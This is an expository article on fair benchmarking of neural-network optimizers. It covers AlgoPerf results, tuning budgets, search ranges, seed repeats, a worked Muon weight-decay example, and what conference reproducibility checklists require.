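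Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues treat Distributed Shampoo's win as evidence that rescaling whole matrices of gradients can beat rescaling each parameter separately, as Adam does. Shampoo clearly beat the baseline, but an externally tuned version of Schedule-Free AdamW, which rescales each parameter separately, came second and was only 2 percent slower. Most of the speedup over the baseline was therefore possible without rescaling whole matrices.

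These averages treat a missed target as reached just as time ran out, which overstates the speedup of entries that fail often. CASPR Adaptive earned credit on only four of the eight tasks yet had the third-highest average speedup. Neither Distributed Shampoo nor the baseline reliably reached the ResNet-50 target, so that task counted as a tie between them.

Several algorithms designed to need no tuning did badly. AdamG, which its developers had presented as parameter-free, reached none of the targets. Schedule-Free Prodigy, which combines schedule-free averaging with an optimizer that estimates its own learning rate, competed under external tuning and reached only two of the eight main targets. An optimizer that was itself a trained neural network took more than twice the ordinary time limit on one of the speech tasks.

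Another self-tuning entry used Nesterov AdamW with three settings in sequence. On the same speech task, it took 1.45 times the ordinary limit, while the baseline, which used one well-chosen setting, took 0.65 times the limit. Schedule-Free AdamW was the only self-tuning entry that beat the baseline. Ordinary papers don't count the failed attempts before a good run, so a method that needs many of them can look as practical as one that works the first time.

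The organizers also estimated how much worse Schedule-Free AdamW did without separate tuning runs. Its self-tuning entry would have come eighth in the external-tuning contest, where its tuned version came second.

The competition included modified tasks, which the organizers chose after the deadline, to discourage entrants from fitting their algorithms to the known tasks. For example, one used a different activation function and another used a different kind of normalization. An entry that failed on a modified task lost its credit for the original. Ignoring this rule would only have swapped two entries in the external-tuning ranking, although the rule may have influenced what people submitted. Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues recommend dropping the modified tasks because they are not worth the resources they require.

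### A well-tuned AdamW in second place

In 2026, the organizers published a new self-tuning round with 13 entries. The table shows eight of them, and its last column gives their ranks when every target is 10 percent easier.

| Rank | Entry | Targets reached, of 9 | Score | Rank with easier targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Schedule-Free AdamW, version 2 (PyTorch) | 6 | 0.568 | 3 |
| 2 | AdEMAMix, set to act like AdamW (PyTorch) | 6 | 0.519 | 7 |
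| 4 | Nesterov AdamW, the earlier baseline (JAX) | 5 | 0.451 | 8 |
| 5 | Schedule-Free AdamW, version 2 (JAX) | 5 | 0.441 | 1 |
| 6 | Muon (PyTorch) | 4 | 0.423 | 4 |
| 10 | Muon (JAX) | 3 | 0.285 | 9 |
| 12 | AdEMAMix (PyTorch) | 3 | 0.246 | 2 |
| 13 | DiLoCo (JAX) | 2 | 0.130 | 13 |

For example, the winner, Schedule-Free AdamW, reached six targets and earned at least 0.95 credit on five of them. It earned only 0.21 on the molecule task, because Muon was more than three times as fast. Its total score was about 5.1 out of 9.

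The second-place entry is named after AdEMAMix, an optimizer that gradually phases in a slow running average of gradients. The entry spread this phase-in over 500,000 steps, but the nine tasks are planned for between 8,000 and 113,000 steps, so the slow average never played a significant role. Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues call the entry effectively equivalent to a well-tuned AdamW, though the equivalence may be looser on the longest tasks, where more than a fifth of the phase-in was completed.

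A second AdEMAMix entry did use the slow average. It came twelfth and missed six of the nine targets, but it tied for the fastest time in language modeling, reaching the target after 27 percent of the allowed time, compared with 38 percent for the version that acted like AdamW. AdEMAMix also came first in Semenov and colleagues' benchmark, which covered only language models, so the optimizer may well be good at language modeling without being a good choice for all nine tasks.

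A well-tuned AdamW, listed on the leaderboard as AdEMAMix, beat every newer optimizer except Schedule-Free AdamW. Anyone who read only the names would conclude that AdEMAMix had beaten every AdamW entry except the schedule-free one. The organizers could discover the discrepancy because AlgoPerf's rules require complete code. A paper that reported the same run without its code could have credited the result to AdEMAMix's slow average.

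### Target scores and ranks

An entry that narrowly misses a target scores zero, just like one whose training diverges. Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues tested how much this matters by rescoring the entries with easier targets. Muon's PyTorch entry rose from sixth place to fourth when the targets were 10 percent easier and to first when they were 12 percent easier. The genuine AdEMAMix entry rose from twelfth to second at 10 percent because it reached seven targets instead of three. The AdamW-like entry fell from second to seventh because other entries' scores rose while its own hardly changed.

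However, the easier targets aren't a fairer test, because easing them all by the same percentage shortens some tasks far more than others. With targets 10 percent easier, the earlier baseline needed only about 5 percent of its original time on the advertising task but 75 percent in language modeling. The new ranking therefore depends on quick early progress on some tasks and nearly complete training on others. It also shows that many entries were close to the original targets, so places in the middle of the table mean little. Schedule-Free AdamW's PyTorch entry stayed near the top throughout, which is more convincing than a single first place.

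### The code behind an optimizer

AlgoPerf measures training time, so its results depend on an optimizer's implementation as well as its update rule. On the advertising task, Muon's JAX entry took almost twice as long per step as the baseline. The PyTorch entry, which divided the matrix calculations among the GPUs and did them at lower precision, took only 1.24 times as long per step as the baseline. The PyTorch entry reached the target on that task and the JAX entry did not, although their hyperparameters also differed.

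Counting steps instead of seconds, which might avoid this problem, moved no entry in the 2026 ranking by more than one place. The test is limited because an entry that ran out of time still counted as having missed the target, even if it might have reached it in few steps.

Bugs can also distort comparisons. The first version of Schedule-Free AdamW could not make steady progress on ResNet-50. The method trains one set of parameters and evaluates an averaged set, but batch normalization had collected its statistics using the parameters from training, not the averaged ones. Version 2 recalculates the statistics for the averaged parameters every third step, which made training stable, although it still missed the target. Without that fix, the failure would have looked like a weakness of the optimizer.

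### One configuration for nine tasks

The self-tuning rules favor an optimizer whose good settings are similar across tasks. To measure this, Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues tried 100 configurations of each of four optimizers on all nine tasks. They scored each run by dividing the time limit by the time the run took to reach the target, then averaged the scores over the tasks. A score of 2 means the run reached the target in half the allowed time.

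| Optimizer | Best single configuration | Best configuration for each task | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesterov AdamW | 0.989 | 1.509 | 65.5% |
| Muon | 0.927 | 1.973 | 47.0% |
| DiLoCo | 0.786 | 1.279 | 61.4% |
| AdEMAMix | 0.583 | 1.403 | 41.5% |

Muon is the best of the four by a wide margin when each task gets its own settings, but Nesterov AdamW is slightly better when all nine tasks share one configuration. The second column of scores is therefore more relevant to a company that repeatedly trains one kind of model and can tune for it, and the first is more relevant to someone who wants a default for many different problems.

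The scores are reported to three decimal places but are less precise than that. When a run missed its target, the researchers fitted a curve to its progress and estimated when it would have reached the target. The learning rate in these runs was scheduled to fall to zero by the end of the step budget, so extrapolating past that point is risky.

Part of the difficulty is that the best learning rates can differ between tasks. For Nesterov AdamW, the top 5 percent of configurations on the two speech-recognition tasks had learning rates that hardly overlapped, although both tasks use the same recordings. The top 5 percent is only five runs out of 100, but the result agrees with Dahl and colleagues' earlier finding that no setting they tried came close to the best on every task.

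The same experiment includes a confounded comparison of robustness. DiLoCo takes a series of ordinary AdamW steps and then applies momentum to their combined change. Only 1 percent of its configurations did very badly, compared with 70 percent for Nesterov AdamW and 71 percent for Muon. Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues call it the most robust of the four optimizers and mention that it had fewer hyperparameters to tune than some of the others. But its learning rates also came from a much narrower range. The highest, 0.001, was just over three times the lowest, 0.0003, while the highest was 500 times the lowest for Nesterov AdamW and 1,000 times for Muon. An optimizer will rarely fail if the search covers only reasonable values, so comparing robustness would require ranges that are equally wide relative to what each optimizer tolerates.

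### Tuning before the deadline

AlgoPerf's rules cover tuning during scoring but don't limit how much entrants tune beforehand, and the tasks, targets and time limits are public. The genuine AdEMAMix entry took its settings from the search just described, which used the same nine tasks that determined its score. "Self-tuning" therefore often means a fixed configuration that someone tuned carefully in advance. Different hyperparameters accounted for most of the gap between the two Muon entries compared earlier, which shows how much advance tuning can matter.

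Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that the targets and time limits also give entrants a rough idea of how long to train and what error to expect, which nobody has at the start of a new problem. This is especially useful for cosine schedules, which need a planned end. An optimizer such as Schedule-Free AdamW, which doesn't need one, benefits less, so its advantage in practice could be larger than its score suggests.

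### Open speed contests

A public contest called modded-nanogpt takes a looser approach. Entrants compete to train a small language model to a set loss as quickly as possible, and they build on each other's code. The baseline is therefore the current record, which entrants keep tuning because they want to beat it. A new method has to beat that record, which is harder than beating a baseline that the method's inventor tuned.

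The contest's weakness is that entrants may change the network and the optimizer together. If a record falls after someone changes both, the time saved may come from either change or from the combination. Separating these effects would require tuning each optimizer on each network, a crossed design like the one Engstrom and colleagues used for PPO and TRPO. Later entrants also choose network changes that work well with the optimizer already in the code, so a different optimizer may do worse on the resulting network than on one designed without the existing optimizer in mind. AlgoPerf avoids this problem by keeping its networks fixed, but it can't reward an improvement that requires changing both the network and the optimizer.

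Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues also object that the contest's runs are short. They cite Wen and colleagues' finding that Muon did best in shorter runs but fell behind SOAP and Kron in longer ones. A record in modded-nanogpt is good evidence that a combination of methods works for that model and training length. Separate tests are needed to find out whether the optimizer alone would speed up a run a hundred times as long.

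## What a fair published comparison requires

MLPerf and AlgoPerf organizers can enforce their tuning rules because they run or check every entry. Ordinary papers have no organizer, so researchers must design a fair comparison themselves and give readers enough detail to judge it. The table lists the requirements in the order a researcher meets them.

| Step | Requirement | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
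| 1 | State the question, including the measure of success | Choosing the measure that happens to favor the new method |
| 2 | Choose a matched or a tuned comparison | Presenting a result at one shared setting as a result about the methods |
| 3 | Give each method suitable search ranges and the same tuning budget | Crediting the new method with the benefit of a better search |
| 4 | Extend a range if the best value lies at its edge | Mistaking the limit of the search for the limit of the method |
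| 5 | Plan every learning-rate schedule to end when the run ends | Judging a baseline whose learning rate is still high |
| 6 | Repeat the chosen settings with new seeds | Mistaking luck for a gain |
| 7 | Compare at several scales, and retune at each | Assuming that small-model results and settings carry over |
| 8 | Report every setting tried, including failures | Hiding how much searching the winner needed |

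### The question and the type of comparison

A method can save data but take more time or memory, so Xu advises choosing the measure of success before picking a winner. *Navigating LLM Valley* also separates fixed-model comparisons, in which every optimizer trains the same network on the same data, from fixed-resource comparisons, in which every optimizer gets the same hardware and time but the network may differ. An optimizer that needs little memory might do worse than AdamW on the same network but better if the saved memory is used for a larger one.

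The right setup depends on what researchers want to find out. To compare the speed of two programs, they should run both with the same settings. To compare the quality of two optimizers, they should tune both. To show that a method works without tuning, they should run it and the method it is compared with at their published defaults, on tasks that neither developer used to choose those defaults.

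Comparing a tuned optimizer with one left at its defaults is risky. In *Descending through a Crowded Valley*, Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig (2021) tested 15 optimizers on eight tasks with four learning-rate schedules, which took 53,760 runs. They ran each optimizer at its defaults and then searched for better settings with 25, 50 and 75 random trials. Trying several optimizers at their defaults and keeping the best worked about as well as tuning a single one, so tuning gains roughly as much as switching optimizers. A paper that tunes only the new optimizer could therefore report an improvement of typical size even if the baseline is equally good.

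Defaults also differ in quality. Any well-tuned competitor could beat SGD and momentum at their defaults, while untuned Adam was often competitive. A comparison at default settings therefore partly measures how well the developers of each method or framework chose those settings.

### Rankings that changed with the search

Choi and colleagues reproduced two published rankings of optimizers and then changed them by tuning more settings. Wilson and colleagues had reported in 2017 that Adam and RMSProp, a related optimizer, gave worse test results than SGD. Choi and colleagues ran the original code on an image classifier and got the same result when they tuned only the initial learning rate. When they also tuned momentum and $\epsilon$, all four optimizers they tested had nearly the same error.

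The other ranking came from *DeepOBS* (2019), an optimizer benchmark suite that also tuned only the learning rate. With only that tuned, plain SGD slightly beat both Adam and momentum on a small language model trained on *War and Peace*. When Choi and colleagues tuned all the settings, Adam beat momentum, and momentum beat SGD.

The original rankings looked suspicious because Adam contains momentum as a special case. By Choi and colleagues' definition, an update rule $N$ contains a rule $M$ if, for any settings of $M$, some sequence of settings for $N$ brings its updates as close to $M$'s as desired. A fully tuned $N$ can then never do worse than a fully tuned $M$. Let $\alpha$ be Adam's learning rate, set $\beta_1$ to the momentum setting $\gamma$ and make $\epsilon$ much larger than $\sqrt{s_t}$. After the first steps, when bias correction no longer matters, Adam's update is

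$$\alpha\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{s_t}+\epsilon} \;\approx\; \frac{\alpha}{\epsilon}\,m_t \;=\; \frac{\alpha\,(1-\gamma)}{\epsilon}\,v_t$$

where $v_t$ is the running sum that momentum uses. This equals momentum's step, $\eta v_t$, if $\alpha = \epsilon\eta/(1-\gamma)$. For a common momentum configuration, with $\eta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, Adam's learning rate must equal $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 1,000, the learning rate must also be 1,000, a million times Adam's usual 0.001. A search over Adam's usual learning rates would never find this setting, so Choi and colleagues searched over the ratio $\alpha/\epsilon$ instead.

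Very large values of $\epsilon$ can be useful. Choi and colleagues got their best ResNet-50 accuracy, 77.1 percent, using Adam with Nesterov momentum and $\epsilon = 9{,}475$. The best values of $\epsilon$ on their four main tasks spanned ten orders of magnitude. Some optimizers still performed better than others after tuning. On a larger language model, Adam reached the target in 60 percent as many steps as momentum.

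Checking that an optimizer performs at least as well as its own special case rarely exposes a weak baseline. New optimizers often extend the baseline with an extra setting, which makes the baseline the special case, so a win for the new method passes the check even if the baseline was poorly tuned.

### Equal budgets for unequal numbers of settings

Because similarly named settings can need different values in different optimizers, Choi and colleagues gave each optimizer its own search ranges. They chose these ranges after a broad preliminary search, and sometimes after a second one. These searches didn't count towards the tuning budget of 10, 50 or 100 trials. Trials that diverged didn't count either, because the search continued until enough trials had finished with a finite loss. If half of an optimizer's trials diverged, it would get about twice as many attempts as an optimizer whose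 trials never did. This is reasonable for finding each optimizer's best result, but the stated budget leaves out some of the trials used to find it.

Teja S, Mai and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, object to choosing search ranges by hand for each dataset. They define an optimizer as an update rule plus a probability distribution over its settings, and use the same distribution for every task. They think an optimizer's developers should supply this distribution. Schmidt and colleagues likewise consider an optimizer flawed if nobody can say where to search for its settings.

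Equal trial counts favor methods with fewer settings. Suppose that good values cover a fifth of each search range and that the settings don't interact. With one setting, 20 random trials have a 99 percent chance of including at least one good value. With three settings, only one combination in 125 is good, and the chance falls to 15 percent. Raising it back to 99 percent would take more than 550 trials.

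This difference is a burden on the user, so *DeepOBS* calls for equal computing budgets even when the methods have different numbers of settings. Still, requiring a method's reliable defaults to be tuned would be unfair. Choi and colleagues and Schmidt and colleagues avoid this by treating Adam with a fixed $\epsilon$ and Adam with a tuned $\epsilon$ as two different optimizers, which lets researchers choose which settings are worth tuning within the budget. On nine tasks, Teja S and colleagues found that tuning only Adam's learning rate was the most reliable option even at large budgets.

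### Edges of the range, schedules and seeds

The best value found in a search is convincing only if worse values lie on both sides of it. Choi and colleagues checked this for every optimizer in every experiment. If the best learning rate is the highest one tried, the search should extend to higher ones. The same applies to the baseline, since extending only the new method's range would bias the result again.

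Each trial's learning-rate schedule also needs to end when the run does, as in the re-run of efficient training methods. Otherwise the search may select settings that look good only partway through training.

A larger search is also more likely to include a lucky run. If many settings are equally good and random variation between runs follows a normal distribution, the best of 5 trials will look about 1.2 standard deviations better than average, and the best of 100 about 2.5. A method with 100 trials would therefore appear to beat an equally good baseline with 5 trials by about 1.3 standard deviations. For Dahl and colleagues' image classifier, whose error ranged over 0.6 points across 20 seeds, this would be a false lead of about 0.2 points.

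Running the chosen settings again with new seeds removes this bias, because the new results played no part in the choice. A setting that was chosen because of a lucky seed will then perform as it ordinarily does. Schmidt and colleagues tuned with one seed and then ran the best setting from each search with ten, which takes much less compute than using ten seeds for every trial.

### A worked example: Muon with scaled weight decay

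Xin applied most of these requirements to a small change in Muon. Muon normally keeps the weight-decay coefficient $\lambda$ constant, while the modified method, Muon-SW, lowers it in proportion to the learning rate:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta\left(1 - \eta_t\lambda\right) \qquad\text{becomes}\qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta\left(1 - \eta_t\lambda\,\frac{\eta_t}{\eta_{\max}}\right)$$

The two decays are equally strong at the peak learning rate, but Muon-SW's shrinks faster afterwards. Over a whole run with Xin's cosine schedule, Muon-SW applies 73 percent as much decay as the other method.

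Xin first gave both methods the same learning rate and weight decay, taken from a formula used for a much larger Microsoft model. The smallest test models had 1.9 million parameters active for each token. Muon-SW's loss was 0.035 bits per byte lower, where bits per byte is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text. On a curve of loss against compute, the gap was equivalent to a 1.52-fold reduction in compute. It was also 35 times the seed noise, so running more seeds would only have confirmed it.

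Xin then tuned each method separately over the learning rate and over the product of learning rate and weight decay, and extended the grid wherever an optimum fell on its edge. Four new pairs of runs at the best settings gave a gap of 0.0026, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.0018 to 0.0034. The compute saving fell to 1.03-fold. The share of the original gap that survives tuning is

$$\text{surviving share} = \frac{\text{gap after tuning}}{\text{gap at shared settings}} = \frac{0.0026}{0.0350} \approx 7\%$$

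The shared settings favored Muon-SW because they made weight decay too strong for both methods. The shared product was about 5 times the best value for constant decay and 3.7 times the best value for Muon-SW. Muon-SW applies less decay over the run, so the excess harmed it less. A user could get most of Muon-SW's benefit by lowering the constant decay.

Muon-SW won with all four seeds, so its remaining advantage is probably real, though small. Before the experiment, Xin set 0.002 as the smallest gap that would matter in practice. The measured gap is larger, but its confidence interval extends below 0.002.

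Xin repeated the comparison on two larger sizes and, to save computation, tuned only the product of learning rate and weight decay. The table includes a matching analysis of the smallest size, so its surviving share is 10 percent here instead of 7. The last two columns give each method's best product as a fraction of the shared one.

| Active parameters | Gap at shared settings | Gap after tuning | Surviving share | Best product, constant decay | Best product, Muon-SW |
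|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 million | 0.0350 | 0.0036 | 10.3% | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| 3.9 million | 0.0311 | 0.0040 | 13.0% | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 15.0 million | 0.0241 | 0.0051 | 21.3% | 0.33 | 0.63 |

The surviving share doubles, but only about half of this rise comes from a larger advantage for Muon-SW. The tuned gap grew by a factor of 1.43, while the gap at shared settings shrank by a factor of 1.45 because those settings were less unsuitable for the larger models. If only the tuned gap had changed, the share would have risen to about 15 percent. The tuned gap is therefore a better measure of the method's value than the surviving share, which is a good measure of how misleading the original comparison was.

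Xin's explanation for the shrinking gap at shared settings, that constant decay's best product moved closer to the shared one, is incomplete because Muon-SW's best product moved closer too. If the two loss curves were equally steep parabolas on a logarithmic scale, the effects of these shifts on the gap would nearly cancel. So either constant decay's loss must rise more steeply when the product is too high, or both losses must become less sensitive to the product as the models grow.

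The best settings also changed with model size, so researchers need to retune at each scale. Xin used the two smaller sizes to predict the best products for the largest, and both predictions were too high. Using them would raise the loss by 0.0014 for constant decay and 0.0020 for Muon-SW. With both methods tuned at the largest size, Muon-SW's advantage was 0.0051. It would appear to be 0.0065 if constant decay used its predicted product and Muon-SW a tuned one, and 0.0031 in the reverse case. Tuning only one method at the final scale could therefore overstate the advantage by about 27 percent or understate it by about 39 percent, even after careful tuning of both on smaller models.

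The evidence that the tuned gap grows with size is weak. The largest models had 15 million active parameters and 94 million in total, and Xin ran only one seed per setting at the two larger sizes. The tuned gap grew by about 0.0015 from the smallest size to the largest, roughly twice its standard deviation between seeds at the smallest size. Also tuning the learning rate lowered the smallest model's gap by 0.001, so doing the same at the larger sizes could remove much of the growth. The best products were also outside the tested range for Muon-SW at the middle size and for both methods at the largest. Extending the searches at those two sizes, as Xin did at the smallest, would be the obvious next experiment.

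### What conference checklists ask for

Machine-learning conferences require or encourage authors to complete checklists on how they ran their experiments. NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest, rejects papers that omit its checklist. Authors state whether the paper gives the hyperparameters and how they chose them, whether it reports error bars or significance tests, and how much computation each run needed. They should also disclose whether the project used more computation than the reported experiments, for example on failed runs. Authors can generally answer "no" without risking rejection for it.

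Authors can complete the NeurIPS checklist without reporting how many settings they tried, over what ranges, or whether they tuned the baseline as much as the new method. Xin could have passed it with the first comparison by listing the shared settings, citing the formula behind them and showing that the gap was 35 times the seed noise. All of this would have been true, but readers would still have believed the compute saving was about 34 percent instead of 3.

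Other checklists ask for more about the search:

| Checklist | What it asks about tuning | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | Final settings and how the authors chose them | Ranges and number of trials |
| ACL Rolling Review | Search results, including runs that stopped early or did not win | An explicit count of trials, and the ranges |
| IJCAI 2026 | Number and range of values tried, and the rule for choosing among them | Whether authors fill in the form at all |

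ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research checklist*, for papers on language processing, also includes a question on whether a reported number is a single run, an average or a maximum. ACL's older *Reproducibility Checklist*, for its 2021 conference, explicitly listed the exact number of runs and the bounds for each hyperparameter as items to report. IJCAI's *Reproducibility* page, for a general artificial-intelligence conference, makes reporting the number and range of values tried a condition for its highest reproducibility rating, but submitting the form is voluntary.

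None of the three current checklists covers whether the baseline had the same tuning budget as the new method. *Navigating LLM Valley* recommends that optimizer papers report this, along with the number of trials per optimizer. Xu also wants papers to report the computation spent on tuning each method and the regions of settings where training failed. *DeepOBS* recommends publishing the relative performance of all the settings tried. Researchers already have these results from the search, so reporting them takes no extra training.

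### Scores at every tuning budget

Comparing only the best scores ignores how much tuning each method needed to reach them. Teja S and colleagues therefore propose plotting the expected best score against the number of tuning trials.

Drawing such a curve doesn't require repeating the search at every budget. Suppose that a researcher has run $N$ random trials and sorted their scores from lowest, $y_1$, to highest, $y_N$. If someone draws $k$ of these trials at random, with repeats allowed, the chance that all of them are among the lowest $i$ is $(i/N)^k$. The expected best score is therefore

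$$E_k = \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^k - \left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^k\right]$$

Teja S and colleagues credit a formula for this calculation to Dodge and colleagues (2019).

Lee and colleagues' mathematics scores for plain LoRA and PiSSA make a useful example, because PiSSA led by 16 points at one learning rate and trailed by almost 13 at another. Applying the formula to six rates between 0.0000063 and 0.002 gives these expected best scores:

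| Learning rates drawn | LoRA (%) | PiSSA (%) | PiSSA's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.9 | 40.3 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 46.1 | 46.0 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 48.3 | 47.8 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 49.2 | 48.8 | −0.4 |
| 10 | 49.5 | 49.3 | −0.3 |

PiSSA is better for someone who will try one learning rate chosen at random from this range. With two or more tries, the methods are nearly equal. The curve shows both facts, whereas a table of best scores shows only that LoRA wins by 0.17 points.

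However, the start of the curve depends heavily on the search range. Plain LoRA fails almost completely at the highest of these rates, 0.002. Without that rate, LoRA leads by 0.4 points on a single draw. Researchers could therefore justify whichever range favors the method they prefer, wide for PiSSA or narrow for LoRA. Teja S and colleagues propose publishing the range with the optimizer and using it unchanged on new tasks, which leaves less room for such choices.

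Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *How Much Progress Have We Made in Neural Network Training?*, argue that random search also exaggerates the time that tuning takes. Random search runs every bad trial to the end, although a person would stop a diverging run after a few steps. They instead use Hyperband, which stops weak trials early and gives the time to stronger ones. In a small study, people looked for the best of ten learning rates, and their progress was closer to Hyperband's than to random search's. Among seven optimizers, Xiong and colleagues found no clear winner across tasks.

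Stopping a run early is safe when it has diverged but risky when it is close to another run. Hyperband may compare trials while their learning rates are still high, and a setting that looks worse at that point may pull ahead once they decay. Stopping such trials can reject the best setting for the full run. This could be especially unfair to methods that start slowly.

Budget curves are also uncertain if they come from few trials. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) introduced the first valid confidence bands for them. *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (2025) reports that such bands, calculated from 48 trials, were uninformative beyond a budget of 8 trials. Its own method assumes that the loss near the best settings is a quadratic function plus noise, which let it produce bands that extend past 48 trials. If that assumption holds, these bands could help show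 whether a method is better or merely had a longer search.

### The cost of tuning and control of the baseline

Tuning with dozens of full training runs is impractical for a model that takes months to train, but small models are often enough to expose a weak baseline. At the speeds Xin measured, the 39 runs of the main grid took about 20 hours on one older GPU, less time than a single run of the largest model in the study. Choi and colleagues noticed afterwards that in many cases fewer than 20 trials would have given them similar results, though only because they had already found good search ranges.

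Researchers who can't tune at full scale can test whether settings from small models transfer. If the expected error from a transferred setting is about as large as the gap between the methods, the comparison is inconclusive. Researchers can then claim only that the new method did better at the settings tested, or that it did better at the model sizes where both methods were tuned.

Shared baselines let many papers reuse the same tuned runs. Schmidt and colleagues published their training curves so that developers of new optimizers could compare against tuned competitors without running them again. A new result is comparable only if it comes from the same tasks under the same conditions, and their runs used small networks and a 2019 version of TensorFlow. Differences between frameworks could create a false gap between optimizers, so a developer would first need to reproduce a few of the published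 runs.

Sharing baselines also reduces researchers' control over their competitors' scores. Schmidt and colleagues go further and call for comparisons by people who did not help develop any of the methods. This removes an incentive to neglect the baseline, but independent researchers can also choose poor search ranges. In Kaddour and colleagues' re-run, for example, Lion's best settings lay at the edge of the search range.

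Publishing the whole search helps whoever ran the comparison, because a skeptic can extend the search instead of starting over. Xin released the code and the results of all 81 runs. Anyone who suspects that constant decay still needed a better setting at the largest size can add the missing runs, each of which takes about 23 hours on the same kind of GPU.
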